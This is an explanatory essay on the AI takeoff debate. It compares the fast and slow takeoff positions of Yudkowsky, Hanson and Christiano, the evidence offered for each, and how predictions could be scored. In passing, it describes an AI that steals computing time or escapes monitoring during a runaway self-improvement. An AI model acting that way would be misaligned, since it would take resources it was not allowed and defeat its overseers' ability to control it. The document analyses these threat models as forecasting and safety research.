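# What each side of the AI takeoff debate says would change its mind, and what happened when its predictions came due

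## What "fast" and "slow" takeoff mean, and what counts as a test between them

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and the takeoff debate is about the speed and shape of that transition. In a fast takeoff (also called "hard takeoff" or "foom"), the change is abrupt, and AI has done little to transform the world beforehand. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI has already transformed the world by the time the strongest AI arrives. Takeoff is different from *timelines*, which are the dates when people expect AI to reach some milestone.

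The debate goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than any person at all intellectual activities could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning that each generation of AI helps to build the next. People use the term loosely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of this feedback, applies it even to cases where humans still do almost all the work or where the gains soon fizzle out. Both sides can accept that recursive self-improvement in this broad sense is already happening, since AI helps to write the code for new AI systems. They disagree about how strongly AI progress will feed on itself, and about what the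 rest of the world will look like when it does.

Whether takeoff is fast or slow affects what people should do now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains that a slow takeoff gives governments some warning and lets researchers test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. In a fast takeoff, safety methods have to work the first time, and whoever builds the first dangerous system may control everything that follows. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* argues that if takeoff is slow, companies will run into many safety problems in ordinary products and assign staff to them, so people worried about catastrophe should look for the problems that industry will miss. If takeoff is fast, those people will have to do most of the safety work themselves.

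### The people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for a fast takeoff in a 2008 debate and has defended the view since. He and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, they answer "Probably" but add that their main argument does not need a fast takeoff.

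Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, expects many AI projects to advance together, with none outrunning the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, succeeded him as the best-known defender of slow takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version that already changes the world radically.

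Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors gave dates for a fast takeoff in *AI 2027*, a scenario they published in 2025. Sceptics of AI self-improvement, such as the technology writer Ramez Naam, doubt that an intelligence explosion is close.

These are leanings, and some of them are mild. Christiano gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In a later comment under *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, he raised that to 40–50%, almost all of it for scenarios close to his dividing line between fast and slow. Hanson's "slow" takeoff would still alarm most people. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* points out that he has argued machine intelligence could make the economy double in a matter of months.

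### Three questions under one word

The terms "fast" and "slow" are confusing partly because they can refer to calendar speed, the smoothness of progress, or how much the world changes before the strongest AI arrives.

The simplest way to define takeoff speed is by calendar time. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. Many of the people now arguing over fast and slow takeoff are describing takeoffs that would all count as moderate on this scale.

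The length of a takeoff also depends on where you start and stop counting. Tom Davidson, a researcher who built an economic model of takeoff, gives two sets of estimates in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. If takeoff runs from AI that can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that can do all of them, he gives about a 50% chance that it takes under three years and an 80% chance that it takes under ten. If it runs from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks instead, the chances fall to about 30% and 70%. The estimates differ because he expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the wider economy, so the count for research starts earlier.

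*Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring takeoff speed by how much useful safety work humanity can do between human-level AI and superintelligence, instead of by calendar time. If AI made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, a few months might be plenty for the necessary safety work. But nobody knows how much work is enough, or how to count it.

Progress is smooth when it has no sudden jumps. Katja Grace of AI Impacts calls such a jump a *discontinuity*, meaning an advance that pushes some measure well above what people would have expected from its past trend. She measures its size by how many years the old trend would have taken to deliver the same gain. Smooth progress can still be very fast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though every point is close in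 height to the points a millimetre away.

Soares has complained that "discontinuity" misdescribes his view. In remarks quoted in *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, he says the central question is whether improvement comes from existing systems moving along their curves or from new systems that come online on much steeper ones. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned without any great jump but much faster than the version of AlphaGo before it. Grace replied that by "discontinuity" she had always meant one system doing much better than the last, so the two may have disagreed less on this point than it seemed.

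The third question is how much weaker AI changes the world first. Christiano's criterion is whether world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. AI can easily improve smoothly without having much visible impact early on. Suppose its output starts at 1% of what humans produce and triples every year, with no jumps. It reaches 27% after three years, which the public might overlook, and 243% after five. Yudkowsky adds that rules and bureaucracy keep weaker AI from being used as fully as it could be, so useful systems may exist for years without a visible effect on the economy. If he is right, a flat growth rate is poor evidence that AI is still weak.

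### Why the "slow" takeoff may be the quicker one

*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, an essay from 2024, argues that a slow takeoff is more likely to bring superintelligence sooner than a fast one, though many readers take "slow" to mean far off. When progress is smooth, useful AI arrives early and people use it to build more AI, whereas if progress comes in one sharp jump, they get little help from AI until near the end.

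Christiano had already written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects *later*, counting from today. Most of the dispute comes from measuring from different dates. Christiano holds the arrival date of superintelligence fixed, so a slow takeoff means AI has more impact before that date. Yudkowsky counts forward from the present. He also objects that the arrival date cannot be held fixed, since it depends on the same beliefs about how AI improves that divide the two of them.

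So early or late timelines do not settle how takeoff will go. A commenter on the 2024 essay imagines that steadily larger training runs lead all the way to superintelligence, which takes 10³⁴ arithmetic operations, and that the first AI able to transform the world takes about a third as many. Both milestones could be decades away and still fall within a year of each other, without any jump in progress. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the strongest argument its authors could find for the opposite combination, that human-level AI should come soon and then improve gradually.

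People can have short timelines and still expect no takeoff. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI risk now expect human-level AI within a few years but do not expect it to change the physical world very much.

### Years of progress per year

Cotra's remedy is to restate the question. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. How many years of progress, at the average pace of the last twenty years, will those fields then make in each calendar year?

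On the fast view, AI spends some months improving its own software while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop of AI improving AI needs robots and chip factories as well as software, so it builds up more gradually and people see physical signs of it before full automation. But even on this view, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Sceptics expect AI to speed up research modestly, or only to keep it from slowing down.

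Davidson and his colleague Thomas Houlden ask the same kind of question about AI itself in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* A *software intelligence explosion* is a sustained acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software, without additional computing hardware. They start from AI that can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in under one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. They think that fitting thirty years of progress into one would require extremely large efficiency gains or a major change in how AI works.

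Three years of AI progress separate GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, from the first ChatGPT, and another three separate ChatGPT's original model from o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models. At recent rates, three years of progress also means a thousandfold rise in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson and Houlden attribute only half of recent progress to software, so three years of AI progress from software alone would take six years' worth of software progress. They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact figures.

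The unit has an advantage over "fast" and "slow" because two people can write down numbers and see how far apart they are. But a single year's total can hide whether a burst of progress is fading or still accelerating. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes the size of the first speed-up from whether progress keeps accelerating afterwards. The second depends on the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

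### What counts as a test

In this debate, a *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger question. For example, one person who replied to Christiano's comment on fast takeoff thinks that AI will hardly need human labour to complement its own. He said that if he came to believe otherwise, he would think a slow takeoff likely.

A *conditional prediction* states what someone expects to see, or how they would update their views, if some condition holds. Cotra's question and the Forethought model both lead to predictions of this kind. Their condition is that somebody fully automates research, and until that happens the forecasts cannot be proved wrong.

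A *retrodiction* is a claim that a theory accounts for something already known. The standard example in this debate is human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains are built alike, yet humans went to the moon. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that a modest change in a mind can enormously change what it can do. Christiano answers that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies will be trying to make every version of their product useful. Retrodictions are evidence for a theory, but weaker evidence than they seem, because everyone knew the answer before building the theory. Alexander lists the comparisons that both men use (nuclear bombs, Bitcoin, the Industrial Revolution, chess engines) and observes that with enough of them to choose from, you can get whatever result you want.

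A forecast made in advance is a better test, and the *likelihood ratio* measures how strong a test it is. Suppose the fast side gives an event a 60% chance and the slow side gives it 20%. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, or 3 to 1. If the event happens, an onlooker should multiply the odds on the fast view by three. If it doesn't, the probabilities to compare are 40% and 80%, so the odds on the slow view double.

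The onlooker's final estimate depends on their starting estimate. Someone who gave the fast view even odds moves to 75% if the event happens and to 33% if it does not. Someone who started at 20% moves to about 43% or about 11%. So even after a clear success for the fast side, a reasonable person can still think its view is more likely wrong than right.

If both sides had given the event 90%, the ratio would be 1 to 1 and the event should not change anyone's mind, however striking it was. This is easy to forget when an impressive new AI model comes out and each side says it expected as much. Sometimes an event is more informative if it doesn't happen. If one side says 95% and the other 80%, the event barely shifts the odds, but its absence shifts them 4 to 1 against the more confident side. If either side never gives a number, the ratio can't be computed.

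That last case is common in this debate, for a respectable reason. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to nuclear fission. When each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to slightly less than one new neutron, the reaction dies out. When it leads to slightly more than one, the reaction runs away. Adding uranium moves that number smoothly through the threshold, and the physics of each collision is the same on both sides. They think intelligence probably has at least one threshold of this kind, and they say nobody knows where it is. Such a theory predicts a lot about what happens above the threshold but very little about next year's benchmark scores if next year's systems are still below it.

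Years of steady progress are therefore weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares. They also get no credit when an AI below the threshold turns out surprisingly good, since their theory did not predict that either. But in his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky did make a prediction about the period before the threshold. He expected world output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, while Christiano expected growth to speed up a great deal first. A large, sustained rise in world growth before superintelligence would count heavily against Yudkowsky. Ordinary growth is harder to interpret, because it fits Yudkowsky's view in every year up to the last one and Christiano's until the acceleration he expects begins.

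## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and the tests it proposed

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, about whether AI would "foom". Both believed that AI would one day matter enormously. Hanson later framed their disagreement more narrowly, as whether one small AI system could improve so fast that it beats the rest of the world combined across a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy. Yudkowsky thought it could. Hanson gave this some chance, but far less than Yudkowsky did.

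### What each man expected to see

Yudkowsky held that human brains are not very hard to improve on, and that a few general insights about how to build a mind would be enough to do it. A team with those insights would not need a huge stock of parts and know-how from across the economy, so recursive self-improvement could happen entirely within a single project. This is why people call such a takeoff "local".

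Yudkowsky recalled in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) that Hanson doubted "architecture", the overall design of a system, matters much. Hanson thought that what mattered was accumulated knowledge about each subject and special-purpose components. He expected many companies to make those components and sell them to one another, so no project could get far ahead of its suppliers.

This rests on a general view about innovation, which Hanson explained in 2019 in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He says progress in most fields is not very "lumpy", meaning that little of it comes in a few big pieces. The best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly from year to year since about 1800, and the few most-cited papers in any academic field collect only a small share of its citations. Big ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work. He argues that a breakthrough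 in one part of intelligence could change everything if there are only ten parts, but that no single discovery will if there are a hundred thousand.

Hanson also responded to the idea of an AI that improves itself. He noted that companies that make productivity tools can use them to make better ones, yet these companies don't pull far ahead of the rest of the economy. People have pointed out differences, such as companies leaking ideas to competitors and losing staff, but Hanson's underlying worry applies to software too. An AI may be able to rewrite any part of itself and still not know which changes are worth making.

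### A curve for each side

Five years after the debate, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to reframe the dispute as a question that historical evidence could settle. He called the central issue *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much more or better thinking an AI gets back for the thinking it puts into acquiring more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

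Yudkowsky was already using the comparison with a uranium pile that he and Soares returned to in 2025, where *k* is the number of new neutrons each neutron produces. He calls the AI equivalent of a *k* below one an "intelligence fizzle". For example, if improvement grows only with the base-10 logarithm of the work invested, a million units of work produce 6 units of improvement. Reinvesting those 6 units raises the total only to about 6.000003, so the AI would make almost no progress however long it kept reinvesting.

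In Yudkowsky's account, a *k* slightly above one produces an "intelligence combustion". AIs join a world economy that already grows by reinvesting its discoveries, they gradually do more of the work, and growth speeds up everywhere. No single AI contributes more than a small part of the total. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it was a fair account.

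His own scenario, the "intelligence explosion", needs both a high return and a short wait between rounds. The first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, shows how much the wait matters. Its *k* was 1.0006, and its output doubled about every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories is like the slow reaction, while one that can rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on existing computers, is much closer to the fast one.

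Hanson and Yudkowsky can both believe in returns above one and still expect very different futures. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its return curve and say which other curves it thinks history rules out. Then anyone who picked a curve to explain one episode would have to use the same curve for the next.

Economic growth has been roughly exponential for many decades, which looks like a *k* just above one and is the natural evidence for Hanson's side. Yudkowsky objects that farming, science and computers all brought large gains, but people could never use those gains to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself, so its growth curve should be steeper than ours. This is a good reason not to predict an AI's growth directly from economic statistics, but it doesn't establish how much steeper the curve would be.

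### Hominid brains and faster chip designers

Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue against the fizzle. Evolution took about two million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and about as long again to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If each gain in intelligence required ten times as much work as the last, the second step should have taken about ten times as long as the first.

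This puts a lower limit on the returns, since they did not fall off exponentially on the way up to human intelligence. Yudkowsky calls this short version "incredibly oversimplified", and it assumes that the two steps were about equally large. The fossils also can't show whether the curve flattens just above the human level. Evolution is a blind search, so a step that was easy for it might be hard for engineers, or the other way round. Hanson would add that most of what humans have achieved since comes from culture and not from better brains.

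The other case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. Engineers kept up this pace for decades with brains that never got faster. Would a doubling still have taken two years if they had thought a million times as fast?

If chip-making were pure thought, engineers who thought a million times faster would cut each doubling from two years to about a minute. But somebody also has to run the experiments and build the factories. Suppose this physical work accounts for a tenth of the two years and can't be hurried. Then a doubling takes at least ten weeks or so, and the millionfold gain in thinking speed yields only about a tenfold gain in progress. The thought experiment therefore shows that thinking faster must help somewhat, but how much it can help depends on how much of the work is something other than thinking.

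If the engineers are themselves programs running on the chips they design, and thinking is the only bottleneck, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the infinite series ends after four years. Something physical would obviously get in the way before then, but we can't use Moore's law to predict how soon, because chip companies never had such engineers. They also hired many more human engineers as the decades passed, which is why modern estimates of returns count research effort instead of years.

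The same issue is the main crux in *Double Cruxing the AI Foom debate*, by the pseudonymous writer agilecaveman (2018), which asks how much of the work of improving AI humans still do just before machines take over the rest. If researchers mostly have ideas that turn out wrong and test them with enormous amounts of computing, humans may account for only a tenth of the process, and replacing them speeds up only that tenth. If researchers mostly think, and their ideas are quick to check, replacing them could speed up nearly all of it.

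The second crux is how easily anyone can tell a real improvement from a fake one. Suppose that 1% of possible changes to a system are improvements, and that your tests catch all of them but also wrongly approve 3% of the rest. You would adopt about three bad changes for every good one, and if the changes are all of similar size, the system would get worse. This example puts numbers on Hanson's point about wisdom. The problem applies equally to human researchers and to AIs, and agilecaveman thinks it makes a slow takeoff more likely but doesn't rule out a fast one.

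### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Google's AI company DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, and the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had studied games by human experts and used two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and no human games. It played against itself repeatedly, learning from those games which moves tended to win. After three days it was better than any human, and it later became the strongest version of AlphaGo yet.

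Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate. People had spent centuries building up knowledge of Go, and the program got better when DeepMind discarded all of it. Hanson had argued that the need for such accumulated knowledge would stop an AI from improving quickly. DeepMind also didn't assemble its program from parts that other companies had developed. In about two years, computers had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far out of professionals' reach, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky argued that if this can happen just because people simplified the architecture, something that looks like foom doesn't even require self-improvement.

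Hanson replied that computer science has always produced simple, general tools that beat humans at particular jobs. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression makes predictions people couldn't. He considered AlphaGo Zero a fine new tool of this kind, but saw no reason to think it was the last one needed, or close to the last. He argued that most real problems require complicated combinations of tools, and that managing this complexity is most of the work. When a reader complained that he was treating the result as no evidence, he said he was treating it as the difference between having N simple general tools and N + 1.

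Go suits this kind of program unusually well. The whole board is visible, the legal moves are limited, and the rules determine who won, so a computer can practise against itself as many times as needed. Very little of the world economy is like that. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He said that if Hanson's side wanted to fall back on the claim that the real world is full of facts that even a very fast AI can't learn quickly, they should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

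The result should probably have shifted an onlooker's view somewhat, but less than Yudkowsky suggests. Neither man had put a probability on anything like it beforehand. Yudkowsky admits that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He takes this to mean that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own position was. He may be right, but his failure to anticipate AlphaGo also looks like a forecasting error.

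There is some doubt about how surprised people were, too. Yudkowsky later recalled that superforecasters had given the original AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He may have had some particular group in mind, but the forecasting site Good Judgment Open stood at 65% on the day before the match, and its rival Metaculus was at 64%. (By then AlphaGo had already beaten one professional.)

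Hanson's answer has its own weakness, because if each new tool is only one more tool, it's hard to see which one would count against him. He said the best evidence about whether broad intelligence has to be complicated is how complicated broad systems turn out to be, and in 2017 the human brain was arguably the only example. One reader who leaned towards Hanson turned this into a usable test, saying he would move towards Yudkowsky if AI systems kept getting more capable over a long period without getting more complex.

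### What would change Hanson's mind

Hanson was more specific in his interview with AI Impacts. He said the most obvious evidence that would change his view of intelligence was big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance. Researchers could test for these by building systems with different architectures, varying the effort put into each, and comparing the results. An architecture that makes a system 10% better is worth having but changes little about takeoff. If it makes the system ten or a hundred times better, one team could suddenly be that far ahead of everyone else, which Hanson said is "really what we're arguing about."

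He would also take notice if scientists found an important architectural difference between human brains and those of other primates. On another occasion he asked people who think AI is special to compile a formal dataset of software projects and show that some group of AI programs stands out for its generality, economic scope and lumpiness. He thought you could use such data to estimate the chance of a local takeoff.

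Hanson agreed that AlphaGo was a lump, but he didn't think it was out of line with the lumps of the previous seventy years of computing. He also mentioned an analysis which found that AlphaGo was ahead of the trend in Go when skill is plotted against time, but on trend when skill is plotted against the computing power devoted to the problem. If that's right, part of what looked like better design came from using more computing power.

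His other signals are economic. He had been studying about 800 kinds of American jobs, which surveyors had rated over two decades from one to five for how automated they were. About 25 fairly mundane variables predicted half the variation, and the pattern had barely changed in twenty years. Greater automation of a job had almost no effect on its wages or on the number of people doing it. He would take a break in that pattern as a sign that something new was going on.

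In *AI Boom Bet Offers* (2014), Hanson also offered to bet against people who said that software was about to take over a large share of jobs. He reasoned that if they were right, demand for computers should rise sharply. Computer and electronics hardware made up 1.56% of the US economy in 2012, and he offered 20-to-1 odds that it would not pass 5% by 2025. Offering those odds makes sense only if you think the chance of losing is below about 5%. He also bet $1,200 against $100 from Chris Hallquist that labour's share of US income, which had fallen from 64% to 58% in a decade, would not drop below 40% by the same date. He made similar offers on the number of computing degrees.

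On 1 January 2025 he added a note saying that he had won, but that Hallquist was nowhere to be found.

These bets were about whether mass automation was close, and Hanson was right that it wasn't. They provide very little evidence about takeoff. Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth until near the end, so a win for Hanson was likely on either man's view.

The warning signs that Hanson still relies on have the same problem. In a 2024 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he put the chance of AI doom below 1%, while Shapira put it around 50%. Hanson was still extrapolating from job automation and still thought human-level AI could be a century off. He said that doom by foom requires a series of assumptions to all hold. Shapira counted seven, and if each were an independent coin flip, all seven would hold less than 1% of the time. Shapira replied that the assumptions aren't independent. For example,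 if an AI has improved enormously and has goals that conflict with ours, it is much more likely that nobody was able to monitor it properly.

Hanson is willing to wait because he expects the jobs figures to change while there is still time to react. Shapira thinks it will be too late by the time they do. Neither can use flat jobs figures to settle the disagreement, since a local takeoff wouldn't show up in them until it was under way.

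### Language models as a test

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are a much better test than a Go program because a single model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, translating, and answering questions about law or chemistry.

Language models support Yudkowsky's view that simple, general methods can go far. Daniel Kokotajlo commented under Yudkowsky's AlphaGo Zero essay that much of it could be said again about GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. A very simple, off-the-shelf design with a lot of computing power beat many kinds of specialised programs without extra training for each task. Hanson had expected breadth to come from combining many specialised tools, but it came largely from training one kind of network on more and more text. This is close to what his sympathiser had asked for in 2017, a long run of growing ability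 without growing complexity. The match isn't perfect, because companies now add curated data, several further stages of training, and tools for searching the web or running code, which are the kind of messy detail Hanson said would matter.

The text used to train language models counts partly for Hanson. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which discarded what humans knew about Go, a language model starts from an enormous amount of human writing on all kinds of subjects, and it would be useless without this accumulated cultural content. But the models absorb it in months. Yudkowsky had asked Hanson's side to write down the assumption that an AI couldn't quickly pick up what people had learned over centuries. That assumption has held up badly, at least for knowledge that people put into writing.

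Hanson has done better on whether one project would leave the rest behind. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a vast number of companies developing AI, with two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, setting the pace. Hanson's picture of a broad market would suggest more than two leaders, and these companies mostly build their own large models instead of assembling them from parts bought from each other. Still, neither has found an architecture that makes it a hundred times better than its rival. You would expect the leaders to be roughly equal if ideas spread and everyone can buy more computing power, the supply of which has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

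There has been no local runaway either, as Naam points out in the title of *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). This is only mild evidence against Yudkowsky's view, since today's systems may still be below his threshold. It would be stronger evidence if AIs took over nearly all of AI research and the leading companies still stayed level with each other.

A participant in one online discussion of the debate thinks it is a mistake to score it at all. On this view, the success of deep learning, the method behind both AlphaGo and language models, contradicts both Hanson and Yudkowsky rather than lying further along the line from Hanson to Yudkowsky. The objection has some merit. Yudkowsky was looking for a few deep insights into how minds work, but companies got most of the way with a modest number of tricks and huge amounts of computing and data, without needing to understand intelligence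 very well.

Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that history had matched his views better than Hanson's. He added that AlphaGo had surprised people with Hanson's outlook, and that you can always find a smooth trend afterwards if you look for one. A critic replied that this was not a forecasting record, because neither man had stated his predictions precisely enough to be scored. Hanson complained in 2019 that Yudkowsky and his allies had stopped engaging with their longest-standing critics once they had won funding and recognition.

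Yudkowsky's claim is fair for the part of the debate about what AI would be made of. His claim is stronger if timing counts, since Hanson said in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away and that "we know we're not close". But timelines are separate from the question that gave the debate its name, which is whether a single project would rapidly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson's prediction on that question has held so far, though the systems that could test it are only now arriving.

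## Christiano's test by the doubling time of world output

Critics complained that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had made predictions precise enough to score. In 2018, Paul Christiano tried to be more precise by defining slow takeoff in terms of world output, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. He predicted that world output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He expected the same pattern at other speeds, with a doubling in eight years before a doubling in two. If output doubles in one year without completing a four-year doubling first, takeoff will have been fast and Christiano will have been wrong.

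Output that doubles in *n* years grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year. An eight-year doubling needs growth of about 9% a year, a four-year doubling about 19%, a two-year doubling about 41% and a one-year doubling 100%. The world economy now grows by a little over 3% a year, which doubles it in about 22 years. Christiano's slow takeoff includes a four-year doubling, during which the economy would grow about six times as fast as it does today. He suggested that AI which was "merely very powerful" might bring growth of perhaps 50% a year, and that incredibly powerful AI would follow some years later, rather than months or decades.

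### What the criterion measures

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* adds AI output to human output and assumes that either can replace the other. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. With human output held constant, the years around that point look like this:

| AI output as a share of human output | Growth in total output that year |
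|---|---|
| 1.2% to 3.7% | 2% |
| 3.7% to 11% | 7% |
| 11% to 33% | 20% |
| 33% to 100% | 50% |
| 100% to 300% | 100% |

Total output grows by 98% over the first four of these years, and ordinary growth in human output would push it past a doubling. This takeoff therefore barely counts as slow, because the four-year doubling finishes just as the one-year doubling begins.

If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, total output first doubles within a single year when AI goes from an eighth of human output to one and a quarter times it. In the four years before that, AI has added only an eighth to the total, so there is no four-year doubling and the takeoff is fast. Neither curve has a jump. In this simple model, the criterion tests how quickly AI's contribution multiplies, with the dividing line at roughly a factor of three a year.

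World output is also a poor measure of progress that is very uneven across goods. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI can make cheaper and half on goods it can't. If the AI-made goods become ten times cheaper, the same money buys 1.8 times as much of the original mix of goods. If they become ten thousand times cheaper, it buys just under twice as much, so output measured with that fixed mix would differ little between the two cases.

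Some people's forecasts depend on the criterion. Daniel Kokotajlo once put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70% in the everyday sense of the phrase, but at about 85% by Christiano's definition. One reason for the higher figure is that, under Christiano's definition, a takeoff is slow only if AI becomes able to speed up the economy a great deal and four years then pass without anyone reaching superintelligence.

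### Why a slightly worse AI should come first

Christiano expects a slightly worse AI to come first because it's usually easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, and many people will be trying. He thinks it would bring almost as much growth and military power as the stronger AI.

Christiano also argues from investors' incentives. If a company can raise a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much to train an AI that could only transform the world, because they would have earned enormous profits during those six months.

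In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano also argued about how fast AI would be improving when its contribution to research overtook the human one. If AI's contribution grew steadily, he guessed, AI would then be taking around a year to become twice as impactful, rather than weeks. He saw no reason for AI to overtake people only once it could double its ability in ten seconds. If some system could foom in a day, he argued, an earlier one could have done it in a month and would have foomed first.

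Christiano made an exception for the case where people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or aren't able to, and then one day change their minds. He thought a hard takeoff would be very likely in that case.

Yudkowsky accepts that, in some sense, a slightly worse AI will exist before the better one, but he denies that it must have nearly as much impact. An AI built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights might be much less than 95% as intelligent, and an AI that was 95% as intelligent might have much less than 95% of the effect. His example is AlphaGo, which contained little new technology but still broke the trend in Go.

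### Smooth curves and sudden jumps in past technology

Britain's economic history supports Christiano. On the graph in Astral Codex Ten, British output rises along a smooth exponential curve, with no visible break at the Industrial Revolution. Chess programs have also improved gradually. These cases show that a transformation can be smooth in hindsight, though the thing that was improving wasn't also doing the research in either case.

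A measure can also change smoothly while the things people care about change abruptly. Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued about how well successive language models predicted the text of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences. The GPT models mostly continued the earlier trend. The writer Gwern objected that the scores don't show why a model at 0.80 is useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless. Yudkowsky called it a shell game to point to smooth underlying trends when the visible abilities are jumpy. Christiano replied that he was happy to predict gradual change in the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it, and that Yudkowsky should propose another measure if he preferred one.

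The most systematic evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which covers 21 case studies and 38 trends in the history of technology. The researchers called a discontinuity moderate if it delivered 10 to 100 years of progress at once, and large if it delivered at least 100. They found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. Twenty of the trends had at least a moderate discontinuity, and 15 had a large one.

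Many of these records were so patchy that any extrapolation was a guess, so jumps may be less common than this suggests. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) therefore picked out the "robust" cases, where she judged that an advance clearly fell outside any plausible continuation of the trend. She found only ten events that had produced a jump both large and robust, the first on her list being the Pyramid of Djoser, from 2650 BC. Another 48 events beat the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but their records were too unclear for her to treat them as clearly remarkable. Grace warns that much of the data is somewhat unreliable and that the method involves many judgement calls, but she expects the broad outlines to be correct.

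You can't get a general rate of discontinuities from these counts, because AI Impacts (2015) notes that it did not try to pick trends arbitrarily. It was looking for jumps, and Discover magazine reported that AI Impacts would pay $50 to $500 for strong examples. If a search with cash prizes found only ten clear, large jumps in several thousand years, such jumps are probably rare, which supports Christiano's position.

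Large technological jumps do happen, though. Nuclear weapons, one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples, were on the project's early list, with a jump equal to about 6,000 years of progress at the previous rate. World output didn't jump at the same time. A technology can therefore make a very large jump without affecting the measure Christiano chose, and Yudkowsky expects AI to do that until the last moment.

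### Chimpanzees, reactors and aeroplanes

Yudkowsky's main evidence is the evolution of humans. Astral Codex Ten points out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships.

Scott Alexander also compares the timescales of evolution and AI. Chimpanzees and humans are separated by about seven million years, out of roughly 500 million since the Cambrian period. The same fraction of AI's history, counted from 1955, is about one year. If AI progressed at that relative pace, chimpanzee-level AI would arrive only a year before human-level AI. It probably couldn't double the economy in that time, so the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's criterion. Alexander calls the comparison very unlikely and forced, which seems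 fair.

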